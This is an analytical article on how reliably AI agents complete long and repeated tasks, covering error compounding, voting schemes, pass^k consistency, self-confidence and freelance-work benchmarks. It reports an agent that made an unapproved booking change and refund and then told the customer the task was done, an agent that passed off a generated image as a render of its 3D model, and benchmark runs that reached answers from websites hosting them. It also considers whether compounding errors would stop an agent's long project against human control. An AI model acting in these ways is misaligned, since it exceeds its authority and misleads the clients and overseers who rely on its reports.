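Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether an agent's hazard rate (its chance of failing at each moment, given that it hasn't failed yet) is constant, because they separate the agent's luck from the task's difficulty. If the rate is constant, the agent should be as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task, since both require two hours without failure. This holds even when tasks vary in difficulty, provided the mix is the same at every length. If the hazard rate falls during a task, the single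 task with the same chance of success is longer than two hours, and if the rate rises, it is shorter.

Zhao applied this to METR's published runs. For the strongest models, the matching task was typically about 79 minutes in the first set of runs and 86 minutes in the second, which points to a rising hazard rate. None of the analyses that Zhao counts as evidence clearly showed a falling rate. The signs of a rising rate appeared in all five leading models in the first set, but in the second set they disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed people doing, which weakens the case for a rising rate.

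The results also don't necessarily mean that agents get worse as they go. An agent that always solves some tasks and always fails others would produce the same pattern in an extreme form, since its second run would add no risk. METR's data tend toward this extreme. Nguyen and Fithian, cited by Zhao, found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. This consistency matters more than whether the hazard rate rises or falls, because the pⁿ model describes random slips that build up, while an agent that fails a task on every attempt is more likely to lack something the task requires.

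### When one error leads to another

Zhao concludes that settling the question requires experiments on the same task at several lengths. Sinha and colleagues had built one in 2025, with a task so simple that a model could hardly fail for lack of knowledge or planning. They gave the model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. Adding turns can make the task as long as needed.

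The researchers first tested two families of openly available models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, without letting them reason before answering. All but the smallest were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of having made no errors. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69, so the models' accuracy was declining during the task.

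Accuracy probably fell either because the transcript grew longer or because it contained the models' own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the transcript with a fake one in which they controlled how many earlier answers were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. The largest models were still nearly perfect when the fake transcript contained no errors, so length alone had little effect on them. The models' accuracy fell as the researchers inserted more errors.

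Sinha and colleagues found that one error raises the odds of the next, an effect they call self-conditioning. Language models learn mainly by predicting what comes next in a text, and the most natural continuation of a text full of wrong sums is another wrong sum. Making the models larger did not remove the effect. Self-conditioning is the reverse of a falling hazard rate, where failure becomes less likely as a task goes on.

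Reasoning before answering stopped earlier mistakes from lowering later accuracy. Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which Alibaba trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before replying, were no less accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers. Deleting old turns from the transcript also helped the models that don't reason, but this only works if the task doesn't depend on the deleted turns.

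Other remedies helped less. Asking models to recheck their running total helped some of them at first, but the extra text filled their memory sooner, and their performance then collapsed faster. The Qwen3 thinking models barely benefited and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only slightly.

The last experiment measured how many additions a model could do in one turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not manage more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If errors were independent and the models corrected none of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro would make about one error in 540 steps and GPT-5 about one in 9,750. At those rates, both models would get a single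 step right more than 99.8% of the time, so a short test would show little difference between them.

None of these models is newer than 2025, and the task is artificial. A running total has one right answer at every step, whereas an agent that books a trip or repairs a program has many possible next moves. Sinha and colleagues also examined records of failed runs on three more realistic tests. They judged by hand that something like self-conditioning was involved in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in a simulated household. In many of these cases, the agent repeated a fruitless search or misjudged its own progress. An agent that reasons well about its next move can still fail in these ways if its notes on what it has already done are wrong.

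### A million steps without an error

If a long transcript full of old errors is part of the problem, one solution is never to let an agent see it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests the most extreme form of this approach on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Earlier research found that leading models did well with up to five or six disks, but their performance fell sharply with more.

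Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate agent, which saw only the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The agent answered with the next move and the resulting position, and the system passed both to the next agent. Every agent used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that does not reason before answering.

Splitting up the work doesn't stop errors from adding up. At one error per thousand moves, the system would still have had essentially no chance of getting through a million. What splitting allows is a check on every move. The system asked for several independent answers to the same move and kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, where all wrong answers agree with one another, the chance that the right answer wins is

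1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Suppose p, the chance that a single answer is correct, is 0.999, and k is the lead in votes an answer needs to win. With k = 1, the first answer wins and voting adds nothing. With k = 2, the error rate falls to about one in a million moves, and the chance of solving the whole puzzle is 35%. With k = 3, the error rate falls to about one in a billion, and the chance of solving the puzzle rises to 99.9%. Raising k by one cuts the error rate about a thousandfold, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

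The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they were not entirely independent. One move took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. The researchers found that a confused model tended to give overly long answers or break the required format, so the system threw away any answer that was too long or badly formatted. This barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, where voting can settle on a wrong answer.

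The steps also have to be small. Votes only count towards a lead if they match exactly, and two agents that each make a long series of choices will seldom make all the same ones. At 99% accuracy per move, an agent making 500 moves would get them all right less than 1% of the time. By the researchers' formula, the system would then need over a hundred times as much computing as with one move per agent. The system must also be able to compare the answers to each step by itself, without waiting to see how the project turns out.

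Voting helped far less in Sinha and colleagues' experiments than in Meyerson and colleagues', probably because the designs differed. Sinha and colleagues' agents voted while still reading a transcript that contained earlier mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues started every agent fresh, accepted an answer only when it had a clear lead in the vote, and discarded suspicious answers.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well because people had already supplied the strategy, every position has one correct next move, and a short ordinary program could solve it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this. They wanted to test the ability to carry out a plan separately from the ability to devise one, and they leave open how many important problems anyone can break into such small steps. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, agents also voted on how to divide up the task, with promising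 results.

The method can fail at bookkeeping. Suppose the firm gives each invoice to a separate agent, which looks for a payment of the same amount. If a customer has paid two invoices with one transfer, no such payment exists, so every agent that checks either invoice will report it unpaid, and the vote will be unanimous but wrong. Splitting the task makes this mistake harder to avoid, because only an agent that sees both invoices could notice that they add up to the transfer. More generally, voting makes a model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, even when it is wrong. If the model gets a step right only 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, voting with k = 3 lowers its accuracy to 23%.

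### A barrier or a rate

The error rate has been falling quickly, so compounding is not a fixed barrier. The best 50% horizon rose from one hour to 27 hours between March 2025 and November 2026, which under the half-life model means the hazard rate fell 27-fold. Engineers have also lowered the error rate without a better underlying model, as in the million-step experiment, which used a small model that was already several months old.

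The rate depends on the work as well as the agent. According to Naam, agents doing real research tasks inside AI companies reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, with the OpenAI figure adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests. At face value, and assuming a constant hazard rate, the Google figure implies a 2.4% chance of a fatal error per minute of work. The four hours on METR's chart for Mythos Preview imply about 0.1%. Part of the difference arises because METR timed people new to the project, who work more slowly than a company's own experts.

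Engineers can also remove random slips much more easily than consistent mistakes. Retries, votes and tests rely on the agent being right more often than wrong, or on something outside the agent that reveals the error. They do little for the roughly one-third of METR's mid-length tasks that GPT-5 failed on every attempt. Those tasks need a stronger model, or a person who knows about the combined transfer.

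This weakens the argument that any long project against human control must fail because its errors add up. The argument is strongest when one mistake ends the project, for instance if people would shut the agent down after a single suspicious action. When an agent can fail unnoticed and try again, pⁿ overstates how much protection its errors provide. That protection is hard to quantify even for the agents of late 2026. With a 27-hour horizon, an agent's chance of finishing a 1,000-hour project is anywhere from one in 140 billion to 7%, depending on which curve is right. None of the 228 tasks behind those curves takes a person longer than 30 hours.

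## Whether an agent succeeds every time it repeats a task

Much office work consists of short, recurring jobs. A firm that gives an agent its invoices needs the hundredth batch to go as well as the first. The agent can fall short because errors add up within a run, or because two runs of the same task end differently. Language models choose their words partly at random, and one different word early on can change the rest of the run. Turning off the randomness doesn't fully prevent this, because servers round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are.

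Researchers describe repeated attempts with a pair of measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. To estimate them, researchers run a task n times and count the successes, c. There are C(n,k) ways to pick k of the n runs, and C(c,k) of those picks contain only successes, so

pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

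pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

They then average the results over all tasks. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent gets one month's invoices right in 16 of 20 runs. Its estimated pass^8 for that month is 12,870/125,970, or 10%. Raising 80% to the eighth power would give 17%. That method overestimates on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the eighth power by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. When k equals n, pass^k is the share of tasks the agent never failed.

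### Two agents that are both right 90% of the time

An agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth has an average success rate of 90%. So does an agent with a 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt. But pass^8, the chance of solving a task on all eight of eight attempts, is 90% for the first agent and 0.9⁸, or 43%, for the second.

The steady agent is easier to supervise, as in the earlier example of the foreign-currency months, because the bookkeeper only has to take over the tasks it can't do, whereas any of the erratic agent's results might be wrong. But if she can't tell beforehand which tasks the steady agent will fail, she has to check all of its work too.

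The erratic agent is easier to improve. Its pass@8 is above 99.99%, compared with 90% for the steady agent, so anyone who can tell a right answer from a wrong one can simply run it again. (Retries also help an agent that needs only one harmful attempt to work.)

If a real agent's average success rate is p, its pass^k must fall between p^k and p. It would be p^k if every task were equally hard for the agent, and p if the agent always passed or always failed each task.

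### From τ-bench to the models of late 2026

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, the AI company Sierra's test of customer-service agents. A language model plays a customer with a request, such as exchanging a lamp or changing a flight. The agent has to question the customer, look up records, follow a written policy and make the right changes. It passes if the database ends in the one correct state and its replies contain the information the customer needed.

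GPT-4o, the best model tested, averaged 61% on the retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance that it succeeds at a task in all eight attempts, was under 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been 2%, so it failed some tasks much more consistently than others. Errors in the test may have caused some of the consistent failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite a later check that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and an agent can't pass a task whose answer key is wrong.

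A successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), added telecom support tasks, in which the customer must also act, for example by changing a setting. GPT-4.1 succeeded on a single try at 74% of the retail tasks and 56% of the airline tasks, but only 34% of the telecom tasks. Its success rate was 18 points lower when it had to guide a customer through steps than when it could take them itself.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) took the same approach on a larger scale in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Their benchmark, ThinkingBox, has 507 tasks from retail, travel, car insurance and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. They ran each task 20 times with each of 18 models. The table compares three of those models with GPT-4o on τ-bench.

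| Model | Test | k | Average success | Pass^k if all tasks were equally hard | Measured pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | τ-bench, retail | 8 | 61.2% | 2% | Under 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | ThinkingBox | 20 | 51.7% | Under 0.1% | 10.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | ThinkingBox | 20 | 57.4% | Under 0.1% | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | ThinkingBox | 20 | 66.5% | Under 0.1% | 47.5% |

Claude Opus 5 beat Kimi-K3 by only nine points on average success, but it had 2.7 times as many tasks that it never failed. Those tasks account for about 71% of its successes. For GPT-4o in 2024, the equivalent share was at most 41%, even though it had to succeed only eight times in a row for a task to count. The tasks differ, but this rough comparison suggests that the best models have become more consistent as well as more capable.

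Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model that anyone can download, is much more like the erratic agent. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 tries, but it solved about 11% every time. Its results were mixed on about 78% of the tasks.

Even 20 successes out of 20 are weak evidence of high reliability, because an agent that fails 14% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, the level METR mentions for some critical work, a firm would need about 149 successes in a row. The real cases would also have to resemble the test, and customers rarely make exactly the same request twice.

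Written procedures can make an agent more dependable on familiar tasks. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks on Apple computers. The best setup solved 85.2% of them at least once in four tries but only 58.6% all four times. The OpenClaw scaffold, which comes with instructions for common jobs, succeeded with Claude Opus 4.6 on 89.4% of the tasks those instructions covered. On the other tasks it had no advantage, and most models did worse with it than with a plain setup that used only screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

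The newest models still fail many everyday tasks. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in November on 100 tasks based on real requests to personal assistants, such as checking a bill or planning a trip. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 61.9%, and Gemini 4 Carbon 58.7%. By the limits above, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 must be between 24% and 62.5%.

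These scores partly reflect strict marking, because an attempt fails if it misses any of its criteria, of which there are typically seven or eight. One task asks for a restaurant that all of a user's guests can reach, afford and eat at. Across all the models, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed, and 331 failed only because they did not name the files behind the recommendation. With GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine attempts failed for this reason in the Codex scaffold, but only one of nine did in the OpenClaw scaffold. Some consistent failures therefore come from the scaffold, and an employer can fix them without a better model.

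### Measuring reliability in four parts

Pass^k measures only consistency, one of the four parts of reliability that Rabanser and colleagues studied. They released a first version of their study, covering 14 models, in February 2026 and announced it in *New Paper*, a post in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter. The final version covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

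The researchers tested the models on 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. They ran each task five times and turned off the models' randomness where they could.

| Dimension | What the researchers did | What they scored |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated each task without changing it | Whether the outcome, the actions, their order and the cost stayed the same |
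| Robustness | Reworded requests, injected faults into a fifth of tool calls, and changed data formats | Accuracy after the change, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100 | Whether confidence matched the success rate, and whether it was higher for successes than for failures |
| Safety | Had another model look for broken rules in the record of each run | The share of tasks with no violation, and the severity of the violations |

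The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Agents usually handled failed tool calls and changed formats well. Rewording the request caused more problems, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead to a completely different web search. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and most of their violations were not severe. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

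Over two years, agents' reliability improved more slowly than their accuracy. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows accuracy ranging from 16.7% to 80% across 15 agents, but overall reliability ranging only from 0.69 to 0.87.

This contrast makes the lag look larger than it is. Every agent already scored at least 0.84 for robustness, a third of the total, which left the total little room to rise. Measured by the distance from a perfect score, the gap between the worst and best agents is 76% for accuracy and 58% for reliability. Reliability still lags on this measure, but it has clearly improved.

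Rabanser and colleagues also found that larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. They suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem, so its runs vary more. Their score for consistent outcomes, (2p − 1)², complicates this finding because an agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect score. Of the 15 agents on the tracker, the four most accurate score highest, at 0.81 to 0.87, but the least accurate comes fifth, at 0.80. The lowest score, 0.55, belongs to an agent that is right about half the time. Size may well make a model's outcomes less consistent while it still fails often, but the most accurate agents are now also the most consistent.

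The February version exaggerated the inconsistency. Because of a mistake in its formula, any task with mixed results scored zero, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got no more credit than one that succeeded twice. While revising the study, the researchers found that agents could access the answers to GAIA questions, in some cases by going straight to websites that host them. They blocked this access, tested newer models and still found that reliability lagged behind accuracy.

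### Whether agents know when they will fail

Of the four dimensions, predictability matters most to a supervisor, because even an erratic agent can be managed without checking all its work if it flags the tasks it is likely to fail. Suppose an agent processes 100 batches of invoices and gets ten wrong. If it flags 20 batches as doubtful and eight of the wrong ones are among them, the bookkeeper can check those 20 and leave the other 80, of which only two are wrong. If it flags 20 batches at random, they will include about two of the wrong ones, and about eight will slip through.

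To decide which batches to check, the bookkeeper needs the agent's confidence to be higher for successes than for failures, which is called discrimination. Calibration, which means that stated confidence matches the success rate, is not enough. An agent that reports 90% confidence in every batch and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish the correct batches from the wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5, and perfect sorting scores 1.

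Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved in recent models, particularly Claude models, although agents remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination had not clearly improved on GAIA and had worsened in some recent models. On Princeton's tracker, AUROC ranges from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent is tied for the lowest score. On τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could raise their accuracy even modestly by declining the tasks they were least confident about. That test has just 26 tasks, so there are few failures to analyze for the strongest agents.

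In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, although the difference was not always statistically significant. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work, instead of just assessing it, gave the best calibration.

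*Last Step Matters* (2026) found the opposite pattern. It compared five signs of uncertainty, including the agent's stated confidence, across 15 model-benchmark pairs. Halfway through a run, none of the signs had an average AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Stated confidence reached 0.85 only after the agent had finished. Combining the five signs did not give earlier warnings.

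*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that a predictor of agent failure can score well on tasks of varying difficulty by identifying the hard ones, without detecting that a particular run is going wrong. It cites a predictor for programming tasks with an AUROC of 0.841. A version given only the problem description, without any of the agent's work, still reached 0.786.

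If an agent consistently fails the same hard tasks, a firm can supervise it by recognising those tasks and giving them to a person from the start. If the agent fails a task on some runs but not others, its supervisor needs a warning from the run itself, and *Last Step Matters* found a useful warning only at the end. A warning at the end is soon enough if the agent has only drafted reminders to customers, but too late if it has already sent them. These results come mostly from models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and the newest models may be better at judging their own work.

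A firm can also set a rule for when an agent must ask, instead of relying on the agent's own doubts. Kundu and Milletari (2026), in *ThinkingBox*, describe a task in which a traveller wants to move from a suite to a deluxe room on a $1,450 hotel booking. Company policy requires a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B made the change without that approval, refunded money, marked the request as solved and told the traveller that it was done. Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, explains that ThinkingBox grades agents on the records they leave behind because their own reports can sound fine whether or not they handled the task correctly.

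Microsoft's researchers then used the same check to train the model, rewarding it when the final records were correct. After 50 rounds of training on tasks outside the benchmark, the model left the booking and payments unchanged in all 20 attempts. The number of ThinkingBox tasks it passed every time rose from 38 to 107. (Li and colleagues' figure of 10.9% would imply more than 38 tasks, so the two sets of runs probably used different settings.) Training can evidently improve reliability quickly where software can check the outcome, but the trained model still passed only 21% of the benchmark's tasks every time.

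## How finished work compares with a professional's

Somebody has to compare an agent's architectural drawings with what a professional would have delivered to judge whether a client would pay for them. Software can't make that judgement, though it can check simpler things, such as whether an agent changed a hotel booking without approval. If agents' work usually falls short of a professional's, employers will still need people to check and finish it, as proponents of the labour-displacement view expect.

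### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI developers, launched the Remote Labor Index (RLI) in October 2025. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had already done for paying clients on the platform Upwork, including 3D models, animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, though half took 11.5 hours or less. The average price was $633 and the median $200. The index excludes work that requires direct contact with the client, physical labour or a long wait for results.

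An agent receives the client's brief and the files the freelancer worked from, and has to deliver finished work. Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept this work as satisfying the brief at least as well as the freelancer's deliverable. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

Scale AI reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the early work failed, so they could agree about as often by chance. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of the projects at random would agree 95% of the time. Brand and Burnham (2026) also point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that little is known about how the evaluators get from a first impression to the view of a client with money at stake. Outsiders can inspect only ten of the projects, and Epoch AI's benchmark review, *Remote Labor Index*, gives the verdict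 "Not enough info".

When the benchmark launched, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%.

Press reports gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators could judge only 218 of its projects before the US government restricted access to the model, so 16.1% corresponds to 35 successes. Anthropic later restored access, and the 15.8% figure, which corresponds to 38 successes in 240 projects, probably includes the 22 missing projects, three of which passed.

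Newer models have overtaken both figures. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's latest model, puts that model at 41.3%.

| Model | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects out of 240 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.0 | 2.5% | 6 | Scale AI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | Scale AI |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | Scale AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | Scale AI |
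| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Scale AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | Anthropic |

Anthropic doesn't identify the judges in its table of scores. Automated judges have overrated new models on this benchmark by a factor of two to three, and a threefold error would bring 41.3% down to about 14%. An error that large is unlikely, because Anthropic's figure for Fable 5.1 is close to the 15.8% that human evaluators gave Fable 5, and dividing it by three would make the newer model much worse than the older one.

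Some of the rise comes from better working conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July the agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a powerful graphics chip when the job needed one, and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. But the organisers had already extended the time limit considerably and installed more software before they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%. Fable 5 also scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same scaffold, so better models probably account for much of the progress.

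At a 41% success rate, an agent still fails most of the projects, so a client can't assume that its work is usable. But the success rate has grown more than sixteenfold, from 2.5%, in little over a year. After about eight months, the 2.5% figure no longer supported the argument that agents can't do professional work.

### A bathroom render with no room behind it

One client wanted to redesign a bathroom. They supplied a scanned land-registry plan, site photographs and measurements, and asked for a clean floor plan with dimensions, some furniture layouts and photorealistic pictures of the new room.

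An architect would normally build a 3D model to the measured dimensions, add surface materials and have software render a picture from it, so that the picture shows a room that fits the space. GPT-5.5 built a malformed model with no surface materials, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and delivered that as the render. The picture was not a view of the model, so the client couldn't rely on it when choosing a bath or working out where the door would open.

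Fable 5 produced the most accurate floor plan and the most detailed 3D model of the three AIs tested in July, but a client wouldn't have accepted the result. On another project, it had to replace the emerald-cut stone in an engagement ring with a marquise-cut one, which is pointed at both ends. Its ring was far better than earlier AIs' attempts, but up close the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded, in a way no professional would deliver.

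These faults are harder to see than those of the first agents. Scale AI found that 45.6% of the early failures involved amateurish quality, 35.7% incomplete work such as a video that stopped too soon, 17.6% corrupt or wrong files, and 14.8% inconsistencies, such as a house that changed shape from one view to the next. Some projects had more than one fault. Clients would notice most of these as soon as they opened the files. But they would also have to open the 3D model to catch GPT-5.5's fake render, and many people who commission a picture of a bathroom don't have the software or know how to use it.

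This case is a problem for the labour-displacement view. The project failed, which is consistent with the view, but the view also depends on people noticing failures, and here the agent's good picture hid a poor model. It is unclear whether the agent meant to deceive anyone, but its intent matters little to a client who pays for the picture.

### Why the automated judge was too generous

Paying experts to inspect every deliverable is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge. It opens the agent's work and the freelancer's in real applications, compares them and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. The researchers adjusted the judge's pass mark using four earlier models, until it passed about 3% of those models' projects, close to the 3.3% that people had accepted. They then tested the judge on two models that they had not used to set the pass mark.

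The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. The judge passed 43 of GPT-5.5's projects and the human evaluators passed 15, so even if the judge's 43 included all 15, it was wrong about the other 28.

The Center for AI Safety attributes this to the judge sharing the weaknesses of the agents it judged. To assess a 3D project, a judge must open it in the right program, turn the model around and inspect its geometry, but agents are still poor at using such software. A judge that can't do this will tend to rely on the picture.

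How the researchers set the pass mark may have added to the problem. When most failures are crude, a judge can get roughly the right pass rate from surface quality alone. The newer models' failures look more like professional work, so more of them meet the same pass mark. If this explanation is right, adjusting the judge again would help only until the next generation of models.

The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match), so it can show which of two models is better, but not whether either is good enough to hire. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about the automated grader for GDPval, its test of office work. The grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

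Using an AI to review work in progress was more useful. Agents tend to overrate their own work, so the Center for AI Safety added a separate critic agent, which opened each deliverable, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent then revised the work until the critic approved it or the money ran out. The Center found that this improved the results but did not publish by how much.

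An AI critic can be useful even when an AI judge is misleading, because judging work is harder than criticizing it. A critic that finds half of the faults in a floor plan still helps improve it. A judge has to know that no serious fault remains, so one that misses half of them will approve a lot of bad work. Firms can therefore use agents to improve each other's output well before they can trust an agent to approve it.

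### Why longer projects were not harder

If agents failed mainly because small errors add up, they should do much better on short projects than on long ones. The median RLI project took a freelancer 11.5 hours. An agent with a constant hazard rate and a 15.8% success rate on that project would succeed on about 85% of one-hour projects and on one in 15,000 projects that take 60 hours.

The actual results look nothing like this. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took the freelancer, each model's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. (GPT-5.5 had only 15 successes to spread over the groups, so a moderate decline could be hidden in the noise, but a steep one could not.)

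On RLI, how long a project takes a person has little to do with how hard it is for an agent. A skilled person can transcribe a piece of music or playtest a real-time game quickly, but current agents can't do either properly. Agents can also finish in minutes some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours. Brand and Burnham looked at the ten public projects and concluded that the longest ones mostly involve a lot of fiddly detail. One freelancer reported spending 60 hours on a 3D model and five short animations of a pair of earbuds, and another spent 30 hours arranging "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments.

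On this kind of work, an agent is more likely to fail because it can't do one part of the job than because it makes a mistake along the way. A firm can plan around that by giving the music transcription to a person, but the next model may be able to do it, and all the projects that depended on the missing skill would then become possible at once. A jump like the one from 17.9% to 41.3% between two versions of Fable is easier to explain this way than as a gradual increase in the length of tasks agents can complete.

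### Why other tests give much higher scores

Models that score poorly on RLI can look nearly ready to replace professionals on tests of office work. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting matched or beat the human expert on 71% of GDPval tasks, while GPT-5.2 at a medium setting scored 2.5% on RLI. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 74% on GDPval, beating the expert on 60% of tasks and tying on 14%.

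GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by people who work in them. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. In one, an account manager at a medical-equipment maker must use a price list to prepare a quote that meets World Health Organization standards. In another, a government service representative answers a question about a retirement savings plan. Experts compare the AI's answer with a human's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

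APEX-Agents, from the AI training company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law that take experts about two hours each. An agent might have to decide whether data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law, using folders that also contain files about an unrelated client. An AI judge checks its answer against a list of facts. In February, the best score was 30%, by Opus 4.6, which had passed 4.2% of the RLI projects. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, but on a revised version of the test, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

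Much of the gap between these tests and RLI comes from the type of work. GDPval and APEX-Agents mostly ask for text, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle best. RLI uses projects whose results an evaluator can judge by looking or listening, so it leans heavily towards design, video and sound. Some of its projects also call for programs such as Photoshop that don't run on the Linux computers the agents use, so the agents have to use less capable substitutes.

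The tests also differ in what counts as a pass. An expert can prefer an AI's report to a colleague's even if both contain mistakes, so the preference doesn't show that a client could use the report. A judge checking a report against a list of facts may miss a bad recommendation that the list doesn't cover. RLI requires the work to satisfy the whole brief.

An agent's score can depend heavily on the grading standard. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of 122 professional tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon earned 77.4% with partial credit but fully passed only 45.9% of the tasks in the same runs. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* is stricter still. It contains 50 tax assignments with 1,789 client files, and an attempt passes only if it earns at least 95% of the available marks. Sonnet 5.5, which also leads APEX-Agents, has the highest score at 10.8%.

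Claude Opus 5.5 has taken all four tests:

| Test | What counts as success | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents, revised version | Marks on a rubric | 73.5% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Partial credit | 71.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Passing the whole task | 43.4% |
| Remote Labor Index | Work at least as good as the freelancer's | 21.3% |
| DAYJOB: Tax | At least 95% of the marks | 9.2% |

A strict standard can sharply lower an agent's score. If an assignment has 20 requirements and an agent meets each one 80% of the time, it scores 80% with partial credit but meets at least 19 of the 20 in only 7% of its attempts. For a tax return, the 7% figure is more useful, because someone has to find and fix the errors in the other attempts.

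Testing harder work can also lower the scores. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields in which they expect the strongest AI to earn the most money, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. The best model they tested scored 12%. It is hard to infer performance on ordinary office work from that score, or performance on chip design from the 74% on GDPval.

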